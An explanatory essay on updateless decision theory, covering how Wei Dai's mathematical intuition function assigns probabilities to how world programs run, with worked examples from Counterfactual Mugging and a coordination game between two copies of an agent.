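# How updateless decision theory assigns probabilities to world programs under bounded computation

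## Why does updateless decision theory need probabilities about how programs run?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for an agent that is itself a computer program. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the theory, which got its name later, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

An agent usually starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the ways the world might be. When it observes something, it does a Bayesian update by discarding the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Then it picks the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. A UDT agent skips the update. It keeps every possibility at its original probability and picks the output with the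 highest expected utility across all of them.

An agent that skips that step has to judge what its output would do even in worlds that its observations seem to exclude. In Dai's formulation those worlds are programs, and following a program to the end can take far more time than the agent has. So the agent needs a way to be partly confident about how programs run.

### The algorithm and its worlds

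Dai asks the reader to take the position of a decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code. It receives a string of bits, X, which encodes all its memories and everything its senses have delivered, and it must return another string, Y. Choosing Y is the whole of the decision. (Running S to see what comes out is no help, because the question is what S ought to be in the first place.)

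Dai also treats the physical universe as a program, P, that runs S as a subroutine, much as a chess program calls a routine for evaluating positions. Since the agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to, S contains a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history fully describes one way a world program might run, with E1 describing a run of P1, E2 a run of P2, and so on. The agent's preferences are a utility function on whole lists ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, so a single number expresses how much the agent likes a combination of histories, one for each program.

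In most examples, how much the agent values what happens in P1 doesn't depend on what happens in P2, so the utility function splits into a fixed weight for each program and a utility for each execution history. These world weights behave like prior probabilities, but they are part of the agent's preferences, and observations don't change them.

When S receives X, for each possible output Y it forms a probability distribution over the lists of execution histories, assuming it returns Y. It multiplies the probability of each list by the list's utility, adds up the products, and returns the Y with the largest total.

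### What follows from an output

Suppose S returns Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S with X then receives Y, and someone who knows the program can trace how this affects the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. He uses "logical consequences" for a wider class that also includes effects on programs that never call S. Such a program might call S′, different code that always returns the same output as S on the same input. The output of S therefore determines the output of S′, although neither refers to the other. S′ could also be linked to S more loosely, by returning only the first bit of S's output or by agreeing with S on only some inputs.

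Logical consequences are much harder to find. A call to S is visible in a program's text, but a routine that computes the same function as S may look nothing like S. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the same function as S.

One commenter under Dai's post proposed a way around this. The world program would call an opaque "oracle" guaranteed to return the agent's output, so every place where the world depends on the agent would be labeled. A reply objected that whoever writes in the labels may be solving most of the problem for the agent, and that an AI that met a predictor in real life would have no reason to model it as an oracle. The reply argued that an agent can't avoid judging the properties of other programs with methods that are sometimes wrong, so it needs a way to handle mathematical uncertainty. I find no answer to that in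 the thread, and it seems right, because the labels make a puzzle tractable for the person who sets it but don't show how an agent could find those dependencies itself.

### Logical uncertainty

The definition of pi determines whether its trillionth digit is odd or even, yet someone who knows the definition but hasn't calculated the digit or looked it up might reasonably give each answer a probability of 1/2. This is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. Given enough time, the person could work out the digit by thinking, without further information, whereas finding out how a tossed coin landed under a cup requires looking.

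Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the result of a computation. If A implies B, coherent probabilities must make B at least as likely as A, so someone certain of the definition of pi must also be certain of each of its digits. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) notes that a distribution satisfying both coherence and Bayes' theorem requires logical omniscience, which is knowing every consequence of what one knows.

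How a world program runs is the same kind of fact as the digit. The agent may have the complete text of P1, and P1 may be deterministic, but the agent may still be unable to say how the run ends. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such questions, describes an agent in the same position, which may need degrees of confidence about an unfamiliar program's behaviour before any proof is available.

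Dai had no theory of this. He called it an open problem and assumed that S has access to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which somehow lets it form beliefs about the likely consequences of its choices. This subroutine, which we will call M, supplies the probabilities in the procedure above, and the rest is addition and multiplication.

### Counterfactual Mugging

A thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted earlier to the same forum, shows how much depends on M. Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and very good at making predictions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 in the first case. The coin has landed, and Omega is asking you for the $100.

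Before the toss, a disposition to pay was worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a disposition to refuse was worth nothing. Once you have lost the toss, paying looks absurd, because the game will never recur and Nesov rules out any earlier contract that might have bound you. One of Nesov's readers argued that if the coin had gone the other way, and Omega had announced that it was withholding the prize because you would have refused, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Another replied that the coin had already gone against him, so handing over $100 now could not raise his chance of getting anything. An agent that updates on the coin refuses to pay for the same reason.

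Dai turned the story into a program, in which the agent pays on heads instead of tails. The program P takes the coin as its input and starts the agent's balance at 100. On heads, P calls S with the input "heads" and deducts 100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, P calls the function Omega_Predict with S and the input "heads", and adds 10,000 if the function returns "give $100". The agent tries to maximise half its balance after the heads run plus half its balance after the tails run.

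The heads run is easy to evaluate because P calls S directly, and the balance ends at 0 or 100 depending on S's output. In the tails run, S's output matters only through Omega_Predict. Dai does not write out the code for Omega_Predict, but the agent has to examine it and try to work out how accurate it is. Let q be the probability M returns for Omega_Predict outputting "give $100" supposing S gives, and let r be the probability supposing S refuses.

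| | S gives on heads | S refuses on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Balance after the heads run | 0 | 100 |
| Balance after the tails run, if the predictor outputs "give $100" | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Balance after the tails run, if it does not | 100 | 100 |
| Probability that the predictor outputs "give $100" | q | r |

The two expected utilities are:

- Give: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q) = 50 + 5,000q
- Refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000r) = 100 + 5,000r

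Giving is better when 5,000(q − r) exceeds 50, or equivalently when q − r exceeds 0.01. Dai said only that giving must make the favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With these stakes, the margin must be more than one percentage point, which is the ratio of the payment to the prize.

A perfect predictor has q = 1 and r = 0, so giving is worth 5,050 against 100 for refusing, and the gap is Nesov's 4,950. Giving can still be better when Omega is far from perfect. If M assigns a 51% chance to a correct prediction whether S gives or refuses, then q = 0.51 and r = 0.49, and giving is worth 2,600 against 2,550. But if q and r are both 0.99, the agent should refuse, because it is nearly sure of the prize whether or not it pays.

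So the decision depends on two numbers, and the theory doesn't specify how to compute them. Two agents could have the same program P, utility function and observation but do opposite things because one agent's subroutine returned a difference of 0.02 and the other's returned 0.005.

It is tempting to read q and r as the predictor's success rates, the sort of thing one could estimate by watching Omega play a thousand games. That isn't quite what they are. Dai feeds the chance in his examples into the program from outside, as the coin is here. If Omega_Predict has no random step of its own, its output on a given S is as fixed as a digit of pi, and a value of 0.9 for q measures how far the agent has got in analysing the code. (A record of past games might be good evidence about the code, of course.)

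The two halves in the calculation are world weights, which are a different kind of number. Another objection to paying concerns these weights. Caspian, a commenter on Nesov's post, imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent gives weight p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, and both predict perfectly, then paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is therefore better only when p is below about 0.33. Even a flawless M would leave this question open, because it is about which worlds count and how much.

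### Why an updating agent can ignore the predictor

An agent that updates on seeing heads gives the tails run a probability of zero. It multiplies q and r by zero, whatever their values, so it never has to examine Omega_Predict. Dai's agent can also leave a world program out of its sums, but only if it determines that the program never calls S with X and that the program's run is logically independent of S's output. Logical independence is a mathematical claim, which the agent must prove or guess at. The claim is false in the mugging, because what Omega_Predict does in the tails run depends on what S does on heads.

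UDT can be explained without probabilities about how programs run. A well-known introduction by the pseudonymous AlephNeil (2010), *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, draws each puzzle as a tree of moves and reduces the theory to one instruction: maximise expected utility without conditioning on what you have seen. Predictors appear in the trees as "telepathic robots" whose moves depend on the player's strategy. In the comments, AlephNeil conceded that the post leaves out logical uncertainty, but doubted that an explanation of UDT needs it. That is reasonable for the trees, because whoever draws a tree specifies the link between player and predictor, which fixes q and r. An agent that receives a program is not given that link. A commenter under Dai's post, who had come upon a similar decision rule with a colleague some months earlier, said that one of the rule's limitations is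 that it treats the optimisation as logically omniscient, so it offers no guidance about something like the trillionth digit of pi.

The demands on M vary greatly with the world programs. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it is drawn, and its predictions are scored by a logarithmic rule. The world program takes a number from 1 to 10!, which fixes the order of the balls, so there are 3,628,800 possible runs. S should be able to deduce that the best probability to give red is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as Bayesian updating would recommend. If it can't, Dai suggests an approximation, in which S generates random prediction rules, calculates the average score of each, and repeats until it finds a good one.

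His third example, at the other extreme, is the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should take this as its default setting. The agent would then have preferences over all of mathematics, and M would have to handle logical uncertainty in any mathematical domain.

### What Dai marked as provisional

Dai presented the search through every possible Y as a simplification and said a real agent would want a cleverer method. Exhaustive search is impractical even for a 100-bit output, which has more than 10^30 possible values. A better search would call M fewer times, but it would leave open what M should return.

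He also called expected utility a "temporary placeholder". This doubt is serious because a program with no random step has only one execution history on a given input. When M spreads its probability over several histories, all but one are mathematically impossible, and it isn't obvious that rules for weighing gambles between possible outcomes carry over to such a mixture. Dai wrote under the post that his proposal had "huge gaps" and that he did not know whether maximising expected utility makes sense in this setting.

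In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine when agents keep their properties over time, and the agents in their several versions of UDT still maximise expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) takes the opposite side, contending that research on updateless agents has been moving towards the conclusion that the most stable of them may be the ones that violate the independence axiom. This axiom, one of those from which expected utility theory follows, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

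As for the subroutine itself, Dai wrote in 2009 that he had "little idea" how to handle logical uncertainty systematically. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. The unsolved problems he lists include how to define what would follow logically from a choice, and whether any such definition would lead an agent to make reasonable decisions.

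## What does the mathematical intuition function take as input, and what does it return?

Dai said what the mathematical intuition subroutine, M, is for, but never defined it formally. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), which Tyrrell McAllister calls a "more-pedantic version" of Dai's own descriptions, McAllister wrote out M's signature, meaning the types of its inputs and output. The note specifies what an explanation of how M works would have to provide, but doesn't give that explanation.

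### The signature in UDT1

In his account of the original version of the theory, which Dai now calls UDT1, McAllister keeps the world programs and the utility function U, which is defined on lists of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. He also requires a set of inputs the agent might receive, a set of outputs it might produce and, for each world program, a set of execution histories it might produce, "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". The mathematical intuition function M takes an input X, an output Y and a list E.

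M(X, Y, E) is the probability that every program Pi would run as Ei if the agent were to return Y on receiving X. For any fixed X and Y these probabilities are never negative, and they sum to 1 over all the lists. The expected utility that the agent maximises is then

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all lists E.

Counterfactual Mugging fits this form if the heads run is P1, the tails run is P2, and the final balance stands for the whole history. The input is "heads". With q and r as before (the probabilities that the predictor outputs "give $100" supposing the agent gives or refuses), M returns:

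| List of final balances ⟨heads run, tails run⟩ | Supposing S gives | Supposing S refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨0, 10100⟩ | q | 0 |
| ⟨0, 100⟩ | 1 − q | 0 |
| ⟨100, 10100⟩ | 0 | r |
| ⟨100, 100⟩ | 0 | 1 − r |

Each column sums to 1, and the zeros mark the lists that the supposed output rules out.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) for the same quantity. His subscript includes only Y because the agent already has X at that point. McAllister's notation shows X explicitly and avoids using P for both a program and a probability distribution, which had caused trouble.

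The argument X only identifies which of the agent's outputs the supposition is about, and M does not treat it as evidence. In the table, the agent has already seen heads, yet M still spreads its probability over the ways the tails run might end.

M returns one probability for a whole list, not a separate probability for each program, so it can represent links between programs. If P1 and P2 both call the same prediction routine on the same arguments, the routine must return the same answer in both, so M should give probability 0 to any list in which the two answers differ.

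### The signature in UDT1.1

Dai revised the theory after he found that UDT1 seemed unable to solve a coordination game between two copies of an agent. He quoted his earlier explanation of the change in a comment on the forum post *UDT1.01* (2024). He had often talked as if UDT1 found the best overall function from inputs to outputs, but the procedure he had written down only finds the best output for the input it receives. He had assumed that choosing each output this way would produce the best overall function.

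UDT1.1 optimises the whole function explicitly. McAllister adds one ingredient, a set of policies that the agent might, for all it knows, be implementing. M now takes only two arguments. M(f, E) is the probability that every Pi will run as Ei if the agent implements the policy f, and the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all lists E.

No input appears anywhere in this calculation. The agent finds the best policy, f*, and only then looks at X and returns f*(X). As long as it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. (It may not get that far, because the number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of inputs.)

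If the agent can receive only one input, M has to estimate the same thing under both signatures. With more inputs, M in UDT1 must also predict the agent's own behaviour. Suppose P1 calls S once with "red" and later with "blue", and the end of the run depends on both answers. M("red", Y, E) specifies only the answer to "red", so M has to estimate how S will answer "blue". M(f, E) in UDT1.1 avoids this because f already contains both answers. M must still estimate everything else about how the programs run, including code such as Omega_Predict, which depends on the agent without calling it.

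### What the signature leaves open

The definition requires only that the probabilities be non-negative and sum to 1. A function that gave probability 1 to the same absurd list, whatever the agent did, would meet both conditions.

*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (2026) separates the rule that scores a probability distribution from the "supposition rule", which turns a candidate action or policy into a distribution. A supposition rule has to specify what the agent supposes to be different, what it holds fixed, and what it allows to change along with the supposition. M is UDT's supposition rule, but its signature specifies only what is supposed to be different, by naming an output or a policy. What is held fixed and what may change are determined inside M and don't appear in the signature.

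The signature also doesn't specify how much information M has about the world programs. Dai's agent "looks inside" them. McAllister believes that Dai generally assumes M has their complete source code, but notes in a footnote that the formalism only requires the agent to know enough about the programs to assign some probabilities to how they would run. In a forum discussion of the note, McAllister suggested that M could also account for uncertainty about which programs they are, though he admitted that "mathematical" would then be an odd name for it.

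Nesov preferred to put that ignorance in the list of world programs. If the agent doesn't know exactly what P1 is, the list can include every fully specified program compatible with what it does know. McAllister asked whether there might be infinitely many, and Nesov replied that a countable list can become a single program that takes an extra parameter. The formalism allows either choice, but I would put the ignorance in the list rather than in M, because M's uncertainty is then purely logical and more computing could in principle remove it.

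The signature also leaves out the computing budget. A mathematical function always returns the same value for the same arguments, but a subroutine that must answer within a second may well return something different from one that has an hour. Nesov remarked in the same discussion that the algorithm would produce different probabilities with more resources. Strictly speaking, either each budget has its own M, or the budget is an argument that the notation omits.

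### Infinite histories, sums and maxima

A program that never halts has an infinitely long execution history, which no agent can store. Nesov observed that a program is already a finite definition of its own behaviour, while someone has to find a finite description of the history. He suggested treating the program as a set of axioms from which facts about its behaviour follow. A possible history is then another set of axioms that describes the behaviour in a different way and may state only particular facts about the run. The mathematical intuition function, M, estimates whether the two sets describe the same behaviour, which can depend on what one assumes about the agent.

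McAllister worried about infinities in the part Dai had spelled out. An agent that can't bound its future memory can't bound the length of its inputs either, so it faces infinitely many policies, and there may be no best one. Similarly, the sum over lists of histories may not be well defined when there are infinitely many lists. McAllister thought infinite histories themselves were not really Dai's problem, because only M and U handle them, and Dai treats both as black boxes.

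There may be no best output, and the sum may not converge. If the agent can return any positive whole number n and gets utility n, every output is worse than the next one. If it gets 1 − 1/n instead, there is still no best output, even though the utilities never exceed 1. The sum always converges when there are countably many lists and the utility is bounded. But if list number n has probability 1/2ⁿ and utility 2ⁿ, each list contributes 1 to the total, so the total is infinite.

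If M assigns independent, even odds between two possibilities at infinitely many steps of a run, every complete history has probability zero. An integral must then replace the sum, and M must return probabilities for sets of histories, such as all those that begin in a certain way, instead of for single histories.

Nesov answered that the formula is "really a definition of optimality of a decision" and doesn't specify how to compute a decision. He gave the example of being told to define as big a natural number as you can. There is no best answer, and your resources limit how good your answer can be. He thought one can sometimes optimise the infinities away, and can almost always find a finite approximation that improves with more resources and ingenuity. McAllister accepted this, but said the description would be better if it specified when such approximations exist.

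I think Nesov is right about the search through policies. A definition can cover infinitely many candidates without anyone having to try them all. His answer works less well when there is no maximum, because no output then satisfies a definition of the best one. If the utility is 1 − 1/n, one could ask for an output within some small margin of 1. If the utility is n, there is no upper bound, and the agent needs some other standard for when to stop.

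### M as a judgement about how programs behave

Nesov also proposed a different form for M. Assume for simplicity that there is one world program. Let A be the agent's own program, B a program that represents a strategy A might follow, X the world program, and Y a program that represents one way X might run. (X and Y no longer stand for the agent's input and output here.) M(B, Y) is the probability that the following statement is true:

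if A behaves like B, then X behaves like Y.

One program behaves like another when it does the same things, even if the code is completely different. All four objects are finite programs, so there is no need to write out an infinite history or an infinite table of inputs and outputs. The value M returns is the probability that a mathematical statement is true, like the probability that a certain digit of pi is odd. The weak point is the "if" in that statement, because an ordinary if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, and A will follow only one strategy.

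Nesov was partly motivated by the fact that a strategy can be interactive: it takes an input and produces an output, the environment prepares another input in response, and so on. He doubted that a mapping from inputs to outputs could represent this. But in both versions of UDT, the input includes the agent's entire memory as well as its current perceptions, so a single mapping can cover an exchange of ten messages as ten calls to S, each with a longer input than the last. Nesov granted that this works, though he wasn't sure it made sense to separate inputs from outputs at all.

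He then shrank the argument instead. If the agent's memories and observations count as part of its program, the program determines what situation the agent is in, and the only thing left to suppose is what it does at this moment. If there are two possible actions, the agent compares "A takes action 1" with "A takes action 2", and a single bit is enough to specify which of these is supposed in the input to M.

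This doesn't reduce the computation M has to do, because the information that used to be in X is now in the agent's program, which M still has to process. M also has to compute what the agent does on every other occasion, since the bit covers only one. Dai replied that he had used this approach in UDT1 and dropped it because of the coordination game.

### World weights and M's probabilities

World weights also look like probabilities, and it is easy to confuse them with the ones M returns. When the utility function splits into weights, it has the form

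U(E) = Σ pr(Pi) · ui(Ei), summed over all programs Pi,

where ui is the utility of a run of Pi taken alone, and pr(Pi) is the world weight. If we put this into McAllister's formula and rearrange, the expected utility of an output Y becomes

EU(Y) = Σ pr(Pi) · (the average of ui over the runs of Pi, using M's probabilities supposing Y).

The output Y affects the averages, but the weights are the same for every output.

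Suppose the agent must return A or B. There are two world programs, P1 and P2, and each feeds the agent's output into a long deterministic calculation that ends by printing 10 or 0. The utility of a run is the number printed, and each program has a weight of 0.5. The agent has the code but no time to run it, and M gives these probabilities:

| | Supposing output A | Supposing output B |
|---|---|---|
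| P1 prints 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| P2 prints 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Output A is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5, and output B is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the agent returns B.

Now suppose the agent studies P2 for longer, and M lowers the 0.8 to 0.6. Output B is then worth only 5, and the agent returns A. It would also return A if M's values stayed as they are in the table but the weights were 0.6 for P1 and 0.4 for P2, because A would be worth 6.2 and B 5.6. The change in M's value reflects something the agent learned about P2's code, whereas the change in weights reflects different preferences, which studying the code would not produce.

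Some utility functions don't split into weights on the programs. In another forum discussion, one participant imagined an agent that cares about the amounts of chocolate it gets in P1 and P2. If it cares about the total, it gives the two programs equal weight. If it cares about the product, its preferences have no such simple interpretation. If the utility in the example is the product of the two printed numbers, the value of output B depends on how the two runs are related. If they are unrelated, both programs print 10 with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and B's expected utility is 32. If P2 is certain to print 10 whenever P1 does, that probability is 0.4, and B's expected utility is 40. The table has the same entries in both cases, so M has to return probabilities for whole lists.

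McAllister had himself confused the two kinds of number. He began a June 2010 forum post by describing a UDT agent as one that cares about all possible worlds according to how probable they seemed to the agent's builders. Nesov asked about the probabilities that M estimates and the agent's decisions control. McAllister first answered that he had meant P_Y. He then changed his answer to M itself, and then to the list ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, which he took to be a list of preferences. Finally he realized that the list is U's argument, and tentatively concluded that the probabilities of worlds are built into U.

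Nesov also made a mistake. He took "P" in McAllister's comment for a world program and called the comment "very very wrong", then retracted that when it became clear that P meant P_Y. They eventually agreed. McAllister added a footnote restricting his post to agents whose utility function has the weighted form above, and said that by "probabilities" he had meant the values pr(Pi). His opening description is fine on that reading.

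Nesov said that different world programs correspond to uncertainty about what the agent observes and where it is in the world, while different histories of one program correspond to logical uncertainty. The participant with the chocolate example said that M's probabilities are part of the solution rather than the problem statement. Whoever specifies the agent's preferences has to supply the weights, so those are part of the problem statement.

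### Weights as a measure of caring

If M doesn't supply the weights, they must come from somewhere else. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considered four things that probabilities over possible worlds might mean. If only one world is real, they may be beliefs about which one it is. If all of them are real, they may be beliefs about which one I am in. If some worlds are more real than others, they may measure how real each one is. Or all of them may be real, and the probabilities may express how much I care about each.

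His main complaint about all four is that they are arbitrary. Probabilities held before any observation should represent total ignorance, but it seems impossible to specify any without including some information. One standard proposal treats the history of the world as the output of a universal computer fed with random bits, but there are many universal computers, and choosing one already adds information. Saying that evolution gave us a sensible starting point doesn't help much, because if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, it needed a starting point too.

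Dai leaned towards the caring interpretation because it accommodates arbitrariness best, as people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admitted that this might just turn a hard problem into a problem about values that may never be solved.

A commenter objected that if the weights are up to us, we might as well put them all on worlds where everything turns out as we wish. He said he would rather not use the simplicity-based probabilities of science, because they allow the world to kill him. Dai replied that the weights follow from what a person actually cares about, and nobody can reset them for comfort, just as nobody changes their utility function to give everything infinite utility. He also asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, the commenter presumably already cares more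 about simple worlds.

That deals with wishful thinking, but I don't think it establishes the caring interpretation. Someone who believes there is one real world, probably a simple one, won't buy the tickets either. The question is still open on the forum. *What does probability really mean* (2022) reports that many people there seem to prefer the caring interpretation, which its author has reservations about. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, which draws on Dai and others, argues that several possible definitions of probability don't really work and describes a plan to look for a replacement.

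This interpretation of world weights is hard to extend to M. Another of Dai's commenters pointed out that many things seem possible to us only because we aren't logically omniscient. Suppose P2 prints 0 when the agent returns B, but the agent hasn't had time to work this out. Then "P2 prints 10" is a false statement about P2, not a description of another world that the agent could care about to degree 0.8.

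## Can the agent's builder choose these probabilities in advance?

Someone has to write the mathematical intuition function, M, before the agent faces any decision. In a small enough problem, M is a table of numbers, so a builder could fill it in by hand and make the agent do anything. In 2010 McAllister and Nesov argued on the forum about whether getting M this way is legitimate. Their example was the coordination game that had led Dai to replace UDT1 with UDT1.1.

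### Two copies that must differ

Dai described the game in a forum post earlier that year. Omega tells you that there is now a copy of you, and that each of you has a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. You must choose A or B without talking to the other copy. If your choices differ, each of you gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The game can be written as a single world program that runs S once on input 1 and once on input 2, then compares the outputs.

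Copies are easy to coordinate when they receive the same input. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes two identical deterministic agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Since the agents must act alike, each can only get 2 or 1, so both should cooperate. In Dai's game the copies receive different inputs, so they can return different outputs, and knowing S(1) is no longer enough to determine S(2).

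Dai considered two things S(1) = A might imply about S(2), and found that neither works. Suppose it implies S(2) = A. By symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so the agent expects nothing from either output. Now suppose it implies S(2) = B. By symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so the agent expects $10 from either output and might as well return A. But the other copy reasons the same way on input 2 and also returns A, so both get nothing.

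In each case the agent faces a tie, and the other copy breaks the tie by the same rule. (The rule "A on input 1, B on input 2" would work, but anyone who writes that rule has already chosen a policy.)

Some commenters found the puzzle trivial. Dai agreed that a person can easily see how to win, but he wanted to know whether an agent could win purely by considering how its output correlates with its copy's. He complained that people tend to explain how they themselves would decide in a given problem, when the task is to design an algorithm for that problem and every other one it might face.

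### Choosing the whole policy

A UDT1.1 agent puts its input aside and compares the four possible policies:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

The last two policies still tie, but the tie does no harm. Both runs do exactly the same calculation, because it doesn't use the input, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same policy. If they choose the third row, run 1 returns A and run 2 returns B. In the story, the agent learns its number before it hears the rules, so it couldn't plan beforehand. It doesn't need to, as long as it ignores the number until it has chosen a policy.

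Later work on decision theory moved from choosing actions to choosing policies. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents a related theory in which the agent asks what would follow if its decision function had a different output. According to a footnote, in the preferred formulation the agent selects a mapping from inputs to actions and then applies it to its own inputs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses a blackmail example to motivate choosing policies. An honest researcher who can predict a stock-trading AI has a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. An agent that decides after seeing the virus pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. An agent that compares the policies "always pay" and "never pay" refuses to pay, so the researcher does not release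 the virus.

Dai called his fix straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and preferences. He thought the game was a bad sign for other cases. If reasoning about correlated outputs can't always coordinate an agent with its own copy, it probably can't always produce a good and fair outcome among agents who want different things. He suggested that the problem might need a top-down solution, with an explicit and fair way to merge preferences.

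### Filling in the table by hand

McAllister thought that UDT1 could handle the game as it stood. The world program has four possible histories, and their utilities are the totals for both copies:

- E: both runs return A, utility 0.
- F: run 1 returns A and run 2 returns B, utility 20.
- G: run 1 returns B and run 2 returns A, utility 20.
- H: both runs return B, utility 0.

In McAllister's notation M(1, A, F) is the probability of F if the agent returns A on input 1. With two inputs, two outputs and four histories, M has 16 entries. Half of them must be zero, because run 1 returns B in G and H, for example, so neither can happen if run 1 returns A. Each row sums to 1, which leaves one free number per row:

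| | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M(1, A, ·) | 1 − a1 | a1 | 0 | 0 |
| M(1, B, ·) | 0 | 0 | b1 | 1 − b1 |
| M(2, A, ·) | 1 − a2 | 0 | a2 | 0 |
| M(2, B, ·) | 0 | b2 | 0 | 1 − b2 |

Each of the four free numbers is the probability that the two outputs differ, supposing the output named in that row. So run 1 calculates an expected payoff of 20 × a1 for returning A and 20 × b1 for returning B, and it returns A if a1 is larger. Run 2 compares a2 with b2 in the same way. The copies win if these comparisons lead one run to return A and the other to return B.

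Dai supposes first that a1 = b1 = 0 and then that a1 = b1 = 1. Intermediate probabilities wouldn't have helped him, because if M treats A and B symmetrically, a1 equals b1 whatever their value, and the agent faces a tie.

McAllister chose the asymmetric values a1 = 1, b1 = 0, a2 = 0 and b2 = 1. With these values, M(1, A, F), M(1, B, H), M(2, A, E) and M(2, B, F) are 1, and the other twelve entries are 0. (One copy of his table in the thread has M(2, A, H) = 1, which must be a slip, since run 2 returns B in H.) Run 1 computes an expected value of 20 for A and 0 for B, so it returns A. Run 2 computes 0 for A and 20 for B, so it returns B. The history is F, and the copies collect $20.

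Nesov called this "cheating" because McAllister had picked the strategies he wanted and then supplied an M that somehow had them built in from the start. Nesov added that the same trick can make an agent take any available action, including the worst one. For instance, setting a1 and a2 to 1 and b1 and b2 to 0 fits the definition of M equally well, but M then treats winning as certain when both runs return A, and they get nothing.

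McAllister answered that he had only given an existence proof. He said that some UDT1 agents win this game, so nobody needs UDT1.1 to find one, and that how to find the right M is an open problem, which Dai hadn't claimed to solve either. This is a weak reply, because nobody doubted that some program returns A on 1 and B on 2, and Dai was asking for a procedure that would find those outputs.

### Conditions that don't mention the answer

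McAllister then tried to derive his table from conditions that a builder could accept without knowing how to win. He proposed three:

- **Binary.** For each input and supposed output, M gives probability 1 to a single history.
- **Accuracy.** The agent really gets the utility it expects from the output it returns.
- **Counterfactual accuracy.** Suppose someone interfered with one run, changed its output and left everything else alone. M must have given probability 1 to the history that would result.

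The first condition makes each free number 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 tables to check. McAllister started with run 1's two rows and worked out what the other conditions required of run 2.

If a1 = 1 and b1 = 0, run 1 returns A. The history will then be E if run 2 also returns A, and F if it returns B. M's rows for run 2 must therefore have a2 = 0 and b2 = 1, so run 2 returns B. The history is F, as run 1 predicted. If someone had changed run 1's output to B, run 2 would still have returned B, giving H, which M also predicts correctly. This is McAllister's original table.

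The other cases go the same way:

| a1 | b1 | Run 1 returns | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | Run 2 returns B, and both win | Allowed |
| 0 | 1 | B | Run 2 returns A, and both win | Allowed |
| 1 | 1 | A or B, by tie-breaker | Run 2 returns the opposite. M wrongly has run 1 winning with its other output too | Fails counterfactual accuracy |
| 0 | 0 | A or B, by tie-breaker | Run 2 returns the opposite. Run 1 expected 0, but the total is 20 | Fails accuracy |

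Exactly two tables satisfy McAllister's conditions, and the agent wins with either one. In the second table, M(1, A, E), M(1, B, G), M(2, A, G) and M(2, B, H) are 1 and all other entries are 0. The two rejected rows are the ones Dai had considered, so the conditions exclude precisely the symmetric reasoning that caused the trouble. No condition explicitly requires the outputs to differ, which is a fair answer to the charge that McAllister built the conclusion into the conditions.

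But the builder still has to choose between the two tables. Nesov asked which one the agent would be given, and why a builder who couldn't say should insist on certainty. McAllister replied that an alphabetical tie-breaker, like the one in UDT1.1, would be enough. If the builder really couldn't choose, no agent would be built.

That reply works for this game, but anyone who gives it concedes much to Dai. The two tables correspond exactly to the two winning policies, so a builder who picks a table alphabetically is doing what a UDT1.1 agent does, only earlier. The builder breaks the symmetry from outside the agent, and both runs inherit that choice.

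The conditions also do less well in other games. They require each run to return its best output given what the other run actually returns. The outputs then form a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every Nash equilibrium happens to win in Dai's game.

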